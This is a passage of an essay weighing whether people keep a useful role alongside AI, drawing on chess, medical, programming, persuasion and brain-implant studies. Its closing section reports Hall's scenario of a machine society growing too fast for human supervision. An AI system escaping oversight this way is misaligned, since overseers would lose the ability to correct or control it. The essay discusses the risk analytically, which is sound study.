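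In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians made 736 decisions, then saw the answer and sources of an AI system called CORA and could change their minds. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, so their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The gain is measured from the physicians' own initial answers, so it shows that CORA helped them. It would show complementarity, meaning that physicians with CORA did better than either alone, only if CORA alone scored below 82.6 per cent.

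### Chess with a partner

In 1993, when chess programs could already beat almost everyone, Vinge suggested tournaments for teams of people and computers. He asked how a person might use the programs' power to get something even better, and hoped the tournaments would do for intelligence amplification what letting computers compete had done for AI.

In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each could use a computer, and they drew 3–3. A month earlier, without computers, Kasparov had won 4–0. The computers had cancelled his advantage in calculation, so in this case giving them to both players made the players more equal.

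In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to anyone in any combination of people and machines. The field included grandmasters with computers and Hydra, a chess supercomputer. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers. In a 2010 essay for the New York Review of Books, Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process beat a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

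One tournament is weak evidence for a general law, but the result fits the condition for a gain. The amateurs understood chess less well than the grandmasters they beat. According to Kasparov, their skill was in getting the programs to analyze the right positions deeply.

It is hard to say when people stopped improving on the play of chess programs alone. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a 2014 freestyle chess event, teams of people and programs, called "centaurs", won 53 games and programs alone won 42. If that reflects a real advantage, people remained useful for at least 17 years after a computer first beat the world champion. But the teams may have had better hardware or preparation. A better controlled test would compare a program with and without a human partner, on equal machines, year after year. I don't know of any such series. Programs improved a great deal after 2014, especially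 once they used neural networks to judge positions.

Correspondence chess is the nearest thing to a continuing experiment. Its international federation lets players use programs, and they have days to think about a move. Players still choose openings and decide which lines the computer should analyze for longer, but what they add is usually too little to win a game. Almost every game in recent world championship finals has been a draw. That doesn't prove that people contribute nothing, since a draw is probably the best anyone can get against near-perfect play. Jon Edwards of the United States won the world title in 2022, but his opponents also had programs, so his victory doesn't show that a person with a program beats a program alone.

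### The average over many experiments

Chess is one game with perfect information and a clear winner. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses a wider sample, combining 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment scored people alone, AI alone and the two together.

Hedges' $g$ is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. By this measure, teams beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two partners working alone by 0.23. On average, then, AI helped people, but using the better partner alone would have given the best score. The second comparison is slightly unfair to teams, because the higher of two noisy averages is more likely to have benefited from luck. This bias seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

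The average combines two opposite results. Teams beat both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where it was better. Two of the three tasks in one study show this difference clearly. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each task. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy and reached 69 per cent with the AI, still below the AI alone. With photographs of birds, people alone reached 81 per cent and the team 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, teams should tend to stop outperforming the AI alone once it becomes better than people at a task.

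Creative work looked more promising. In tasks with open-ended answers, teams beat the better partner working alone by 0.19, while they fell short by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options. But only 34 comparisons involved creative work, and the gain could have been chance. In over 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each partner in advance, so the analysis provides little evidence of what a better division of labour could do.

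Most of those systems were older than today's language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeat the analysis with generative AI only, combining 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also include AI alone, they do worse, by 0.35, than the better of the two working alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces this shortfall to 0.20.

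So far, generative AI hasn't produced the complementarity that the earlier results on creative work suggested. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This fits the argument about overrides, since a person doing a separate part can't override the AI's correct answers. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and they warn that the link may not be causal.

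The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it tends to lag behind the newest models. It also relies on AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, in what they call a sanity check.

### Doctors and diagnosis

In medicine, several trials also tested the AI alone on the doctors' written cases. In late 2023, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult diagnostic cases. Some physicians had only their usual references, and others also had GPT-4. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such studies, access to GPT-4 made no measurable difference to the physicians' scores, but GPT-4 alone scored far higher than they did. Goh's team suggested that physicians wrote poor prompts or stuck to their first impressions, but the trial didn't test either explanation. *Calibrated Reliance on Large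 Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* adds that the comparison with GPT-4 alone was only exploratory.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to make GPT-4 a better partner for clinicians by instructing it to assess each case independently, compare its view with the clinician's, and comment on the disagreements. Some of the 70 clinicians saw the AI's opinion first, while others answered first and could then revise. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed three cases with or without ChatGPT-4o.

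| Trial | Model | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4, late 2023 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | Customised GPT-4, winter of 2024–25 | 75% | 82% | 87% or 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | The same | 75% | 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Rheumatology students | ChatGPT-4o | 32.4% | 77.5% | Lower than the team |

Everett and colleagues give the AI's own score as 90 per cent in their summary and 87 per cent in their results. Either figure rests on only 30 answers, too few to show reliably whether the AI and the teams performed differently. When clinicians answered first, their answers also appeared to influence the AI's supposedly independent assessment. This undermines the design, because an AI that repeats clinicians' mistakes can't help correct them.

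The students were right only about a third of the time without the AI, yet with it they did better than the AI alone. Complementarity can therefore occur even where people are weak on their own. But three cases are very few to rate a model on, and a different three might have put the AI ahead.

A more recent trial, added later to *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), used a much stronger model. In it, 101 American generalist physicians answered real questions that other doctors had sent to specialists. Physicians who could consult GPT-5.4 did better than those with only conventional resources, but worse than the leading models alone. They exchanged messages with the AI fewer than twice per case on average and often left out its good recommendations.

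Wu and colleagues calculate that physicians would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the AI, if they had included those recommendations. So each had included something the other left out. This is encouraging, but the calculation relies on hindsight, because it selects the recommendations that specialists had rated appropriate, and a physician at work doesn't know which ones those are.

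The models also made dangerous mistakes, and more than 80 per cent of the severe ones were omissions, which are harder for people to catch. A doctor reading an AI's advice can strike out a bad drug, but must assess the case independently to notice that the advice left out a test.

Other evidence from medicine is patchy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten suitable studies up to June 2025, in which teams of people and AI did not always outperform AI alone. Combined scores for diagnosis and treatment rose by about 5 percentage points with AI, but in a new setting the change could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

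Results on written cases may not carry over to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics with 9,691 patients. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had AI assistance and 2.0 per cent of the others, with no clear difference after statistical adjustment. The trial had no group treated by AI alone. Such a group would be hard to create because somebody has to examine the patients, whereas a written case already includes the examination findings.

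### Programmers who won't work without it

Trials of programmers show how quickly such results go out of date. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 16 developers listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, mostly Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, on each of 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent.

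Those developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects had strict standards, so AI could help them less than it could help a newcomer. The result is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

METR (2026), which had run the trial, began another in August 2025 with newer tools. Tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for ten developers from the original group and 4 per cent less for 47 new ones, though the uncertainty ranges for both figures include zero. METR considers the figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 without it.

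Neither trial had an AI-alone group, so they measure how much AI helps people but can't show whether people with AI do better than AI alone. If AI cuts a job from 20 hours to two, we would also want to know what the developer contributes in those two hours and whether the software would be worse without that contribution.

### Persuasion and forecasting

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well people and AI change political opinions. British participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it in a text chat with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The AI systems included ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Compared with a chat about something else, ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 percentage points. Elite debaters, who had prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up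 to £1,000, shifted them by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The debaters then spent about eight hours studying their own conversations and what the AI would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a separate study, AI raised the amount people donated to charity from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

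No group in these experiments had a person and an AI working together during the conversation. The AI normally wrote about 294 words in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers restricted the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, so a team whose human member typed every message would probably lose most of the AI's advantage. If the person only approved messages, the team would keep the length but lose the speed. The experiment didn't test length and speed separately, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage such a team would keep.

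False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and the number of claims mattered most. So a human partner who deleted the AI's false claims would probably lower the team's persuasion score, though most of us would still want them deleted. Whether a person improves the work therefore depends on what the experimenter chooses to measure.

People and AI can also be combined by averaging their forecasts, so neither has to override the other. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues compared a forecasting system built on GPT-4 with the average forecast of a human crowd. On the Brier score, a measure of error where lower is better, the system scored 0.179, the crowd 0.149, and a weighted average of the two 0.146. The gain is tiny, but it is complementarity, since adding the system improved on the crowd's forecasts even though the system was less accurate overall. A crowd is also closer than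 a single doctor at a screen to what the people-plus-tools view describes. The crowd may add less to the forecasts of newer models. In mathematics, the models worked on the Erdős problems without guidance, so that test doesn't show what a mathematician working with GPT-6 Astra would have added.

### Does the larger unit rescue the people-plus-tools view?

Supporters of the people-plus-tools view can object that these trials test one person on a set task, usually within an hour or two, while their view is about whole societies, which choose their problems and hold somebody responsible for the results. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that their method excludes tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone, which is where a partnership would matter most.

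In the medical trials, "AI alone" describes only the last step. A doctor had already noticed that something was wrong, examined the patient and put the question into words. In NOHARM, 29 physicians rated the possible actions to provide a standard for scoring. For *AutoAnalysis* itself, AI agents did nearly all the reading, but three people decided that the question was worth asking and what would count as an answer. A trial that gave the same list of papers to people alone, agents alone and both together wouldn't measure the value of those decisions, because every group would start with them already made.

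But judging groups instead of individuals doesn't always favour people with AI. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that ideas from generative AI made individual writers' stories more creative but also more like one another. In Henrich's model of culture, a population with less variety improves more slowly. A tool can therefore help each person who uses it while making the group worse at finding anything new.

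The objection can also stop predicting anything if its supporters adjust it to fit every result. If a machine beats doctors at diagnosis, a supporter can say that people still choose the cases. If it learns to choose cases, the supporter can say that people still run the hospital, and if it runs the hospital, that people still founded the society that wanted one.

A hospital may require a doctor's signature because patients want somebody to take responsibility for mistakes, even if the doctor's changes lower the average score slightly. That would give the doctor a role without showing that the doctor improves the diagnosis.

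The claim about choosing problems could be tested by having researchers and AI agents each propose questions. The same agents would then try to answer all of them, and experts would judge the answers without knowing who proposed each question. If the researchers' questions keep leading to more valuable results, people are contributing something that trials with set tasks don't measure. If the agents' questions do just as well, a supporter of the claim would have to name some other human contribution, preferably before the next trial. Testing claims about institutions would require comparing whole laboratories or firms with different mixes of people and agents over years. That would be slow and expensive, and the models would change several times before the results came in.

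## Connecting brains to computers

In nearly all the experiments on human–AI teams, people and AI communicated through a screen and keyboard. If this narrow connection limits the teams, a direct link between brain and computer might help. People would then stay central by becoming partly machines.

### Kurzweil's merger

Ray Kurzweil is the best-known defender of this idea. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He put the singularity in 2045. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates.

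His mechanism combines exponentially cheaper computing, scanning that gives scientists a working model of the brain, and microscopic robots that travel through the blood vessels to connect neurons to computers outside the skull. The artificial part of a person's mind would start small and grow, so there would be no single moment when a machine replaced the person.

Kurzweil denies that merging people with computers would create a separate intelligence. He regards a person as a pattern that changes over time and remains the same pattern as it gradually spreads into new material. He also expects the new intelligence to grow up inside human society and "continue to represent the human civilization". This second argument would hold even if nobody merged with computers. By that standard, Good's ultraintelligent machine could also count as human, since people would have built it.

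Kurzweil's own numbers make the first argument harder to believe. He expected that by 2045 the machine intelligence created in a single year would be about a billion times as powerful as all human brains in 2005. In a merger on that scale, neurons would do roughly a billionth of the computing. The pattern might survive that growth, but it is hard to say what the original neurons would still contribute.

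Some of Kurzweil's predictions are also behind schedule. He thought the best way to build machine intelligence was to understand the brain first, and he expected brain scanning to help produce an effective model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. Developers instead built capable AI by training networks on text, with little help from brain scans. Nobody has put the kind of robot he describes into a human brain, and the neuroscientist David Linden doubts it would have room to move around.

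Kurzweil's case rests on exponential growth, but the number of neurons scientists can record at once has grown slowly. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that it had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, getting from 1,000 neurons to the roughly 16 billion in the human neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, would take 24 doublings, or nearly 170 years. A useful merger might need far fewer neurons, and newer methods may be faster, but cheaper computing alone won't connect brains to computers.

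### How an implant reads the brain

A brain–computer interface reads signals from the nervous system, or writes signals to it, and links it to a computer. An implant that moves a cursor works roughly like this:

1. A surgeon or a surgical robot places thin electrodes in the part of the brain that controls the hand. People with paralysis can usually still produce activity there by trying to move.
2. When a nearby neuron fires, its voltage changes for about a thousandth of a second. A chip amplifies these pulses, filters out noise and counts them.
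3. The participant tries to follow a moving target while software learns which patterns of firing go with which attempted movements.
4. The software then works backwards from each new pattern to the movement the participant probably intends, and moves the cursor.
5. The participant sees where the cursor went and corrects it.

For the third step, a simple model says that each neuron fires fastest for one direction of movement:

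$$r = b + m\cos(\theta - \theta_p)$$

Here $r$ is the firing rate, $b$ its average, $m$ the strength of the response, $\theta$ the direction of the attempted movement and $\theta_p$ the neuron's preferred direction. Suppose a neuron that prefers rightward movement has a $b$ of 20 pulses a second and an $m$ of 10. If it fires 25 times a second, the person is aiming 60 degrees above or below rightward. A second neuron with the same $b$ and $m$ that prefers upward movement would fire about 29 times a second if the person is aiming above and 11 if below, so its rate shows which direction is correct. Real neurons are noisy, so decoders combine signals from many of them.

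Speech implants have electrodes in brain areas that control the mouth and larynx. A decoder estimates which sounds the person is trying to make, and a language model picks the most likely words.

The output contains very little information compared with the recording. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, explains why an implant needs a detailed recording anyway. He compares the implant to a speed camera, which must photograph a number plate in high resolution even though the number itself takes only eight bits per character to send.

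### Why writing is harder

A small sample of neurons is enough for a decoder to estimate where a person is trying to move their hand. An electrode that stimulates the brain, however, activates any nearby neurons, including some with different functions. Engineers also need to know which pattern of activity would produce the perception they want. Users can see a decoding error when a cursor goes astray, but a stimulation error may just seem like a strange perception.

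The successes so far mostly use pathways that the brain already has. Cochlear implants restore useful hearing with about 20 electrodes. Retinal implants have a worse record, and *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) called them "altogether unsuccessful" because every patient was still legally blind. A trial of a newer implant, PRIMA, has since weakened that verdict. In results published in 2025, 26 of the 32 people with damage to the centre of the retina who completed a year with the device could read noticeably more letters on an eye chart.

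Vinge estimated in 1993 that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about 1 megabit per second, if engineers understood the fine structure of vision and could place electrodes very precisely. He thought that adding a new pathway, rather than using an existing one, might require electrodes to be in place while the embryo's brain was forming, and he suggested trying this on animals. This method would not help an adult who wanted to keep up with AI.

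Copying a skill into the brain looks harder still. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives the example of transferring a pianist's brain activity to somebody else. The pattern would have to suit the second person's hands, muscles, sense of touch and way of correcting mistakes. Stimulation might speed up practice, but the person would still need practice to fit these parts to one another. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write facts or abstract ideas, which don't depend on a person's hands.

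### Ten bits a second

Even with a perfect implant, a person might not be able to use it quickly. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits, or ten yes-or-no choices, per second. A very fast typist produces two words a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so with five letters to a word,

$$2 \times 5 \times 1 = 10 \text{ bits per second}.$$

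Slow fingers don't seem to be the reason, since the rate is also low when people only have to memorize. Some people can inspect a Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it. The cube has about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements, so a champion who inspects it for 5.5 seconds takes in 65 bits, or 11.8 per second, before making a move. A memory champion who studied a shuffled pack of cards for 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second.

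The senses take in far more. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can carry up to 100 megabits per second, based on a million fibres that each fire at most 50 times a second and carry about two bits per pulse. This is a hundred times Vinge's figure of 1 megabit per second, but people seem to extract only about 10 bits per second from what the nerve carries. At Vinge's rate, the text of a 100,000-word novel would arrive in half a second, but nothing suggests that anybody could understand it that quickly.

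Elon Musk founded Neuralink, the best-known implant company, partly because he thinks fingers are too slow for people to be "symbiotic with AI". Zheng and Meister call the belief that people have far more to express than their bodies allow "the Musk illusion". They predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well.

Their figure is a round number, and the rates in their table vary widely, from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, with speech at 39. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) puts the capacity for selecting and prioritising information at only 3 to 4 bits per second.

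The estimate also leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told the New York Times that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip (Zimmer, 2024). Angle calculates that even a crude description of the body's posture, with 14 groups of joints in ten possible positions each and ten updates a second, takes about 465 bits per second. But Sauerbrei accepts the estimate for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter for telling a computer what to do. Even if the estimate were too low by a factor of five, people couldn't expect to communicate thousands of times faster.

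A more serious doubt is whether the brain has a faster stream of thought that never shows in behaviour. A mathematician may think for an hour before she writes a line, and these measurements count only the line. Jiang treats this as an open empirical question, but an implant would help only if the mathematician could use the half-formed ideas it extracted.

### What implants can do now

Neuralink reported its main results in January 2026 in a review of its first two years of trials. In the company's cursor test, participants click on squares in a grid. With about 1,000 squares, each correct click conveys about 10 bits, so 10 bits per second is roughly one correct click a second. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's own figures, able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse. Several trial participants have reached that range, and one exceeded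 10 in his first week.

Such scores depend on the test. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a study from 2026, people with an ordinary mouse managed only about 5 to 6 bits per second. With Brainfingers, a headband that needs no surgery, they managed less than half a bit. Clicking on random squares also carries more information than writing English at a similar speed, as the lower rates for text in this table suggest:

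| Channel | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge's example of a useful link for stroke patients, 1993 | | 100 |
| Very fast typing | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Neuralink cursor, best result (company claim) | | Over 10 |
| Neuralink typing with imagined finger movements (company claim) | Up to 40 words a minute | 3.3 |
| Stanford speech implant, 2023 | 62 words a minute | 5.2 |
| Speech implant from the University of California, Davis, 2025 preprint | About 56 words a minute | 4.7 |

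The text rates assume one bit per letter. The Stanford system got about one word in four wrong. The Davis system is slightly slower but far more accurate, and a man with the nerve disease ALS used it at home for thousands of hours. Normal speech is only two to three times as fast, so the best implants are approaching what an able-bodied person can do, a great achievement for someone who cannot speak. They are already useful, though they fall well short of Vinge's 100 bits per second.

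Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, with trials open in the United States, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The company said at the time that its device had caused no serious adverse events. In November it said it had passed 30 participants and the US regulator had approved a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that the regulator has approved only the trial, not the implant. Only hundreds of people have received broadly similar brain implants from any company or laboratory, according to NDTV's *Speech-Impaired Man Uses Brain Implant To Say "I Love You", Video Viral* (2026).

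Other companies have bolder plans. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, launched in January 2026 with about $250 million but no results in people. It hopes to use molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes to exchange information with many neurons without putting an implant in brain tissue. Paradromics claimed in 2025 that its device had read more than 200 bits per second from the brains of sheep, using a decoder to identify the tones they were hearing. This is good evidence about the device, but the test did not measure intentional communication.

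### Who would do the thinking?

The main objection to merging brains with computers is that the brain would be the slow part. Suppose a writer takes an hour to produce 500 words. At 51 words a minute, the average Zimmer reports from a study of 168,000 volunteers, typing takes about ten of those minutes. An implant that transmitted each word as soon as she chose it would therefore cut the hour to about fifty minutes. A computer that also chose the words would save her much more time, but it would then be doing the writing, which it could do without an implant.

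She would also have to decide which thoughts to send. Jiang points out that a decoder may pick up words a person is only considering, reading silently or trying to suppress. In 2025 a group that included Stanford researchers showed that an implant could decode inner speech. It sometimes detected numbers that participants were counting silently, though they had not been told to speak. The researchers tried a safeguard that starts decoding only after the person thinks of a password. This protects privacy, but if she has to check each message before it goes out, she can send messages only as fast as she can check them.

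Kurzweil wants to extend the brain itself, which is a better answer than a faster keyboard. About 200 million fibres connect the brain's two halves. If each fired once a second and carried two bits, the halves would exchange 400 megabits per second, while the person still acted at around 10 bits per second. That lower rate limits what people can tell a machine, but it doesn't directly limit what an artificial part of the same mind could exchange with the rest.

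Such an extension would need more connections than anyone can build, since Neuralink's implant has about a thousand electrodes. It also might not make anyone think faster. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit around 10 bits per second, and the brain has tens of billions of neurons, yet people consciously pursue one line of thought at a time. Zheng and Meister consider the reason an open problem. If a shortage of neurons isn't the cause, adding artificial ones may give a person more knowledge without more speed.

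The other reply accepts that the machine would do most of the thinking and gives the person a different job. The science-fiction writer David Brin proposed this division, and Vinge (2010) paraphrased his proposal in notes for a talk. The computer would be a new layer on top of the neocortex and supply processing power, while the organic part would supply what people have always been good at, "desire, setting goals and aims".

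Low bandwidth is not a major obstacle to this, because a small choice can settle a much larger one, as in Ashby's example of the two plumbers. Someone who gave instructions at 10 bits per second for 2,000 hours a year could express 72 million bits, enough text to fill more than 100 novels. The brain is a partial precedent, since the neocortex does a great deal of planning in the service of much older drives such as hunger and fear. But evolution shaped the neocortex and those drives together in one body, whereas engineers would have to deliberately design a computer to serve a person's desires.

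Brin's division has two weaknesses. The first is that people need some understanding of their options to know what they want. If the machine finds a plan too complicated for its owner to follow, she has to choose from a summary, and whatever writes the summary strongly influences her choice. The second is specific to implants. If a device can write to the brain as well as read it, it might change what its owner wants, and her desires would no longer be an independent source of goals. An implant that only reads avoids this problem but adds little to what a keyboard can do.

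A merger might still be useful for a while. Vinge (2005) hoped that amplification would let researchers keep up as a runaway approached, so that somebody could still exercise thought and control even if the transition went no slower. He was less hopeful about the long run, remarking in his 2010 notes that biological life "doesn't have legs" in this context.

### The slower biological route

Biologists might instead improve the brain itself, which was another of Vinge's routes. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated in 2014 that picking the best of ten embryos might raise a child's IQ by about 11 points, given a very good genetic test. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that selection with the tests then available would raise it by about 2.5 points.

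Better tests would raise the gain, but a child conceived in 2026 would probably not begin a research career until around 2050, after Kurzweil's date for the singularity. Drugs or gene therapy for adults could work sooner, but no known treatment makes a healthy adult dramatically more intelligent.

### Are amplified people safer?

Keeping a human brain in the system may not make it safer. Vinge had argued since 1993 that people's evolved rivalries might make them more dangerous, once amplified, than a machine built from scratch. In 2005 he passed on a similar warning from his friend Mike Gannis, who pointed to himself as he joked that there was only one person he would trust to become a god first.

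The argument is stronger as a case against amplified people than as a case for machines. A model trained on human writing isn't designed entirely from scratch, and it may have picked up some of the same rivalries. Someone who wants power and has an obedient machine attached is also dangerous because Brin's division works and the organic part supplies the goals.

Vinge suggested two ways to reduce the danger. The first is for governments and others to encourage public research on amplification, since nobody can effectively ban secret military research on it. The second is to spread the benefits to as many people as possible, because humanity as a whole is already wiser than any one person. He later added that a sudden, extreme amplification would not be especially safe, while a gradual one would give everyone else time to respond.

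Even with wide access, people who merge with machines would be vulnerable to whoever supplies the machine part. When the main makers of early retinal implants went out of business, their patients were left with unsupported hardware in their eyes. A merged person could lose part of her mind in the same way.

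## Would people keep a role in a society of machines?

People might share in a growth of intelligence without implants, as members of a society that includes machines. Heylighen's Global Brain was an early version of this idea, and Evans and colleagues published the most developed recent version in March 2026. They argue for it mainly from history, and they think the usual picture of the singularity, in which a single mind improves itself to godlike intelligence, is almost certainly wrong.

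In their account, each earlier "intelligence explosion" produced a new social unit that could do more thinking than its members could, and none came from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy put social intelligence into institutions that outlast the people in them. For example, they consider the Sumerian system of grain accounts more intelligent than the scribe who kept the accounts without understanding what they did for the wider economy. They expect the next explosion to resemble a growing city, with eight billion people dealing with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents.

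The first of these historical cases fits poorly. Evans and colleagues cite Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, but Dunbar's evidence is that primates in larger groups have a larger neocortex, which is a change in individual brains. The later cases fit better, though only people could have done the work of a Sumerian granary.

### Voices inside one model

Evans and colleagues also rely on an experiment reported in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and to ordinary chat models, including close relatives of both. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count conversational moves in the reasoning, such as posing and answering a question or objecting to an earlier idea.

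On the same problem and at similar length, R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than its relative's to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. Gemini also estimated the number of perspectives, and in R1's reasoning on one chemistry problem it found five, including a sceptical one that kept rechecking assumptions. The researchers tested Gemini on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned 82 per cent of the words to the right person in debates with two speakers, and 69 per cent in those with four. So Gemini is fairly good at telling real speakers apart, but that doesn't establish that a model's reasoning contains anything like separate speakers.

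Two experiments tested whether the conversational style helps. Both used a number puzzle called Countdown. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, a solver might find $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$. In the first, the researchers took a small model derived from R1, found an internal feature that is active on words like "Oh!" in conversation, and made that feature stronger or weaker. In the second, they trained small models on either dialogues or monologues, with the same problems and correct answers, before reinforcement learning on the puzzle.

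| Experiment | Less conversational | More conversational |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the "Oh!" feature (27.1% correct when left alone) | 23.8% | 54.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B after 40 training steps | About 28% | About 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B after 150 training steps | About 18% | 40% |

Kim and colleagues also trained a Qwen model without any example dialogues, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent, and its output contained more questions and disagreements, although the researchers had not rewarded these. Its accuracy eventually matched that of the version first trained on dialogues.

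These are good reasons to think that a conversational style helps small models with arithmetic puzzles, but they are weaker evidence that reasoning is social, because people also write "Oh!" or "Wait" when they notice their own mistakes. Strengthening the feature did make the model check its result nearly six more times per puzzle, but in the paper's statistical analysis, checking and planning account for only about a fifth of the gain in accuracy.

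In the study by Kim and colleagues, all the voices come from one model, and another model wrote the example dialogues. So if good reasoning does need several points of view, a machine can apparently produce them without a person taking part. The study supports having a plurality of viewpoints, but it gives no reason to expect a lasting role for people and perhaps counts slightly against one. Kim and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They suggest using research on human teams to organise groups of AI agents.

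### Superintelligences made of people

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he told an audience at Harvard that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures have abilities that people lack on their own. He is right by the collective definition of superintelligence, since no individual could build an airliner or run a postal service.

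Weyl also argues that AI systems become dangerous and less useful when engineers separate them from people, because the systems then lack the feedback that would keep them stable and have no place in how people produce things. He gives the example of Kaizen, a Japanese approach to manufacturing. Factory workers who received carefully chosen information about the whole production process found better ways to do their own part. This is a good argument for keeping workers informed in a factory that depends on them, but it would not be an argument for keeping the workers if sensors and agents could supply the same feedback.

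A collective can also leave people out. Evans and colleagues want to govern AI agents through institutions, and they point out that a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. If that is true, a court could carry on after machines had filled all three roles. A company can likewise keep its name, contracts and customers while it replaces its staff one at a time.

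Evans and colleagues write that "humans remain in the loop", but they support this with a principle about what people ought to do, taken from the founders of the United States, that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't require the regulator to be human. In their own examples, a labour department's AI system audits a company's hiring algorithm, and a court's AI system checks the risk assessments of another branch of government. They consider it ineffective for a financial regulator to send business graduates with spreadsheets against AI trading platforms, which is a reason to replace the people who do the checking.

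### Trading with people, then without them

J. Storrs Hall's 2008 workshop paper *Engineering Utopia* describes how a society of machines might drift away from people. As Sotala summarises the argument, an AI system that improves itself has to compete with a whole economy that is improving too, so it does better to specialise in what it is best at and buy everything else. This keeps people in business at first. But machines that think faster than people can also exchange ideas with one another much faster than with people. In Hall's scenario, a community of AI systems grows from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in a decade.

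That is growth by a factor of about 167,000. At a steady rate, the community would double roughly every seven months. It would be equivalent to about 12 million people after five years, fewer than live in some cities, and 1.5 billion after nine, so people might not notice anything alarming until most of the decade was over. Hall thought people couldn't supervise such a community in real time, because a "cultural revolution" might spread through it in minutes. If he is right, a society of machines would be no easier to control than the single mind that Evans and colleagues consider unlikely.

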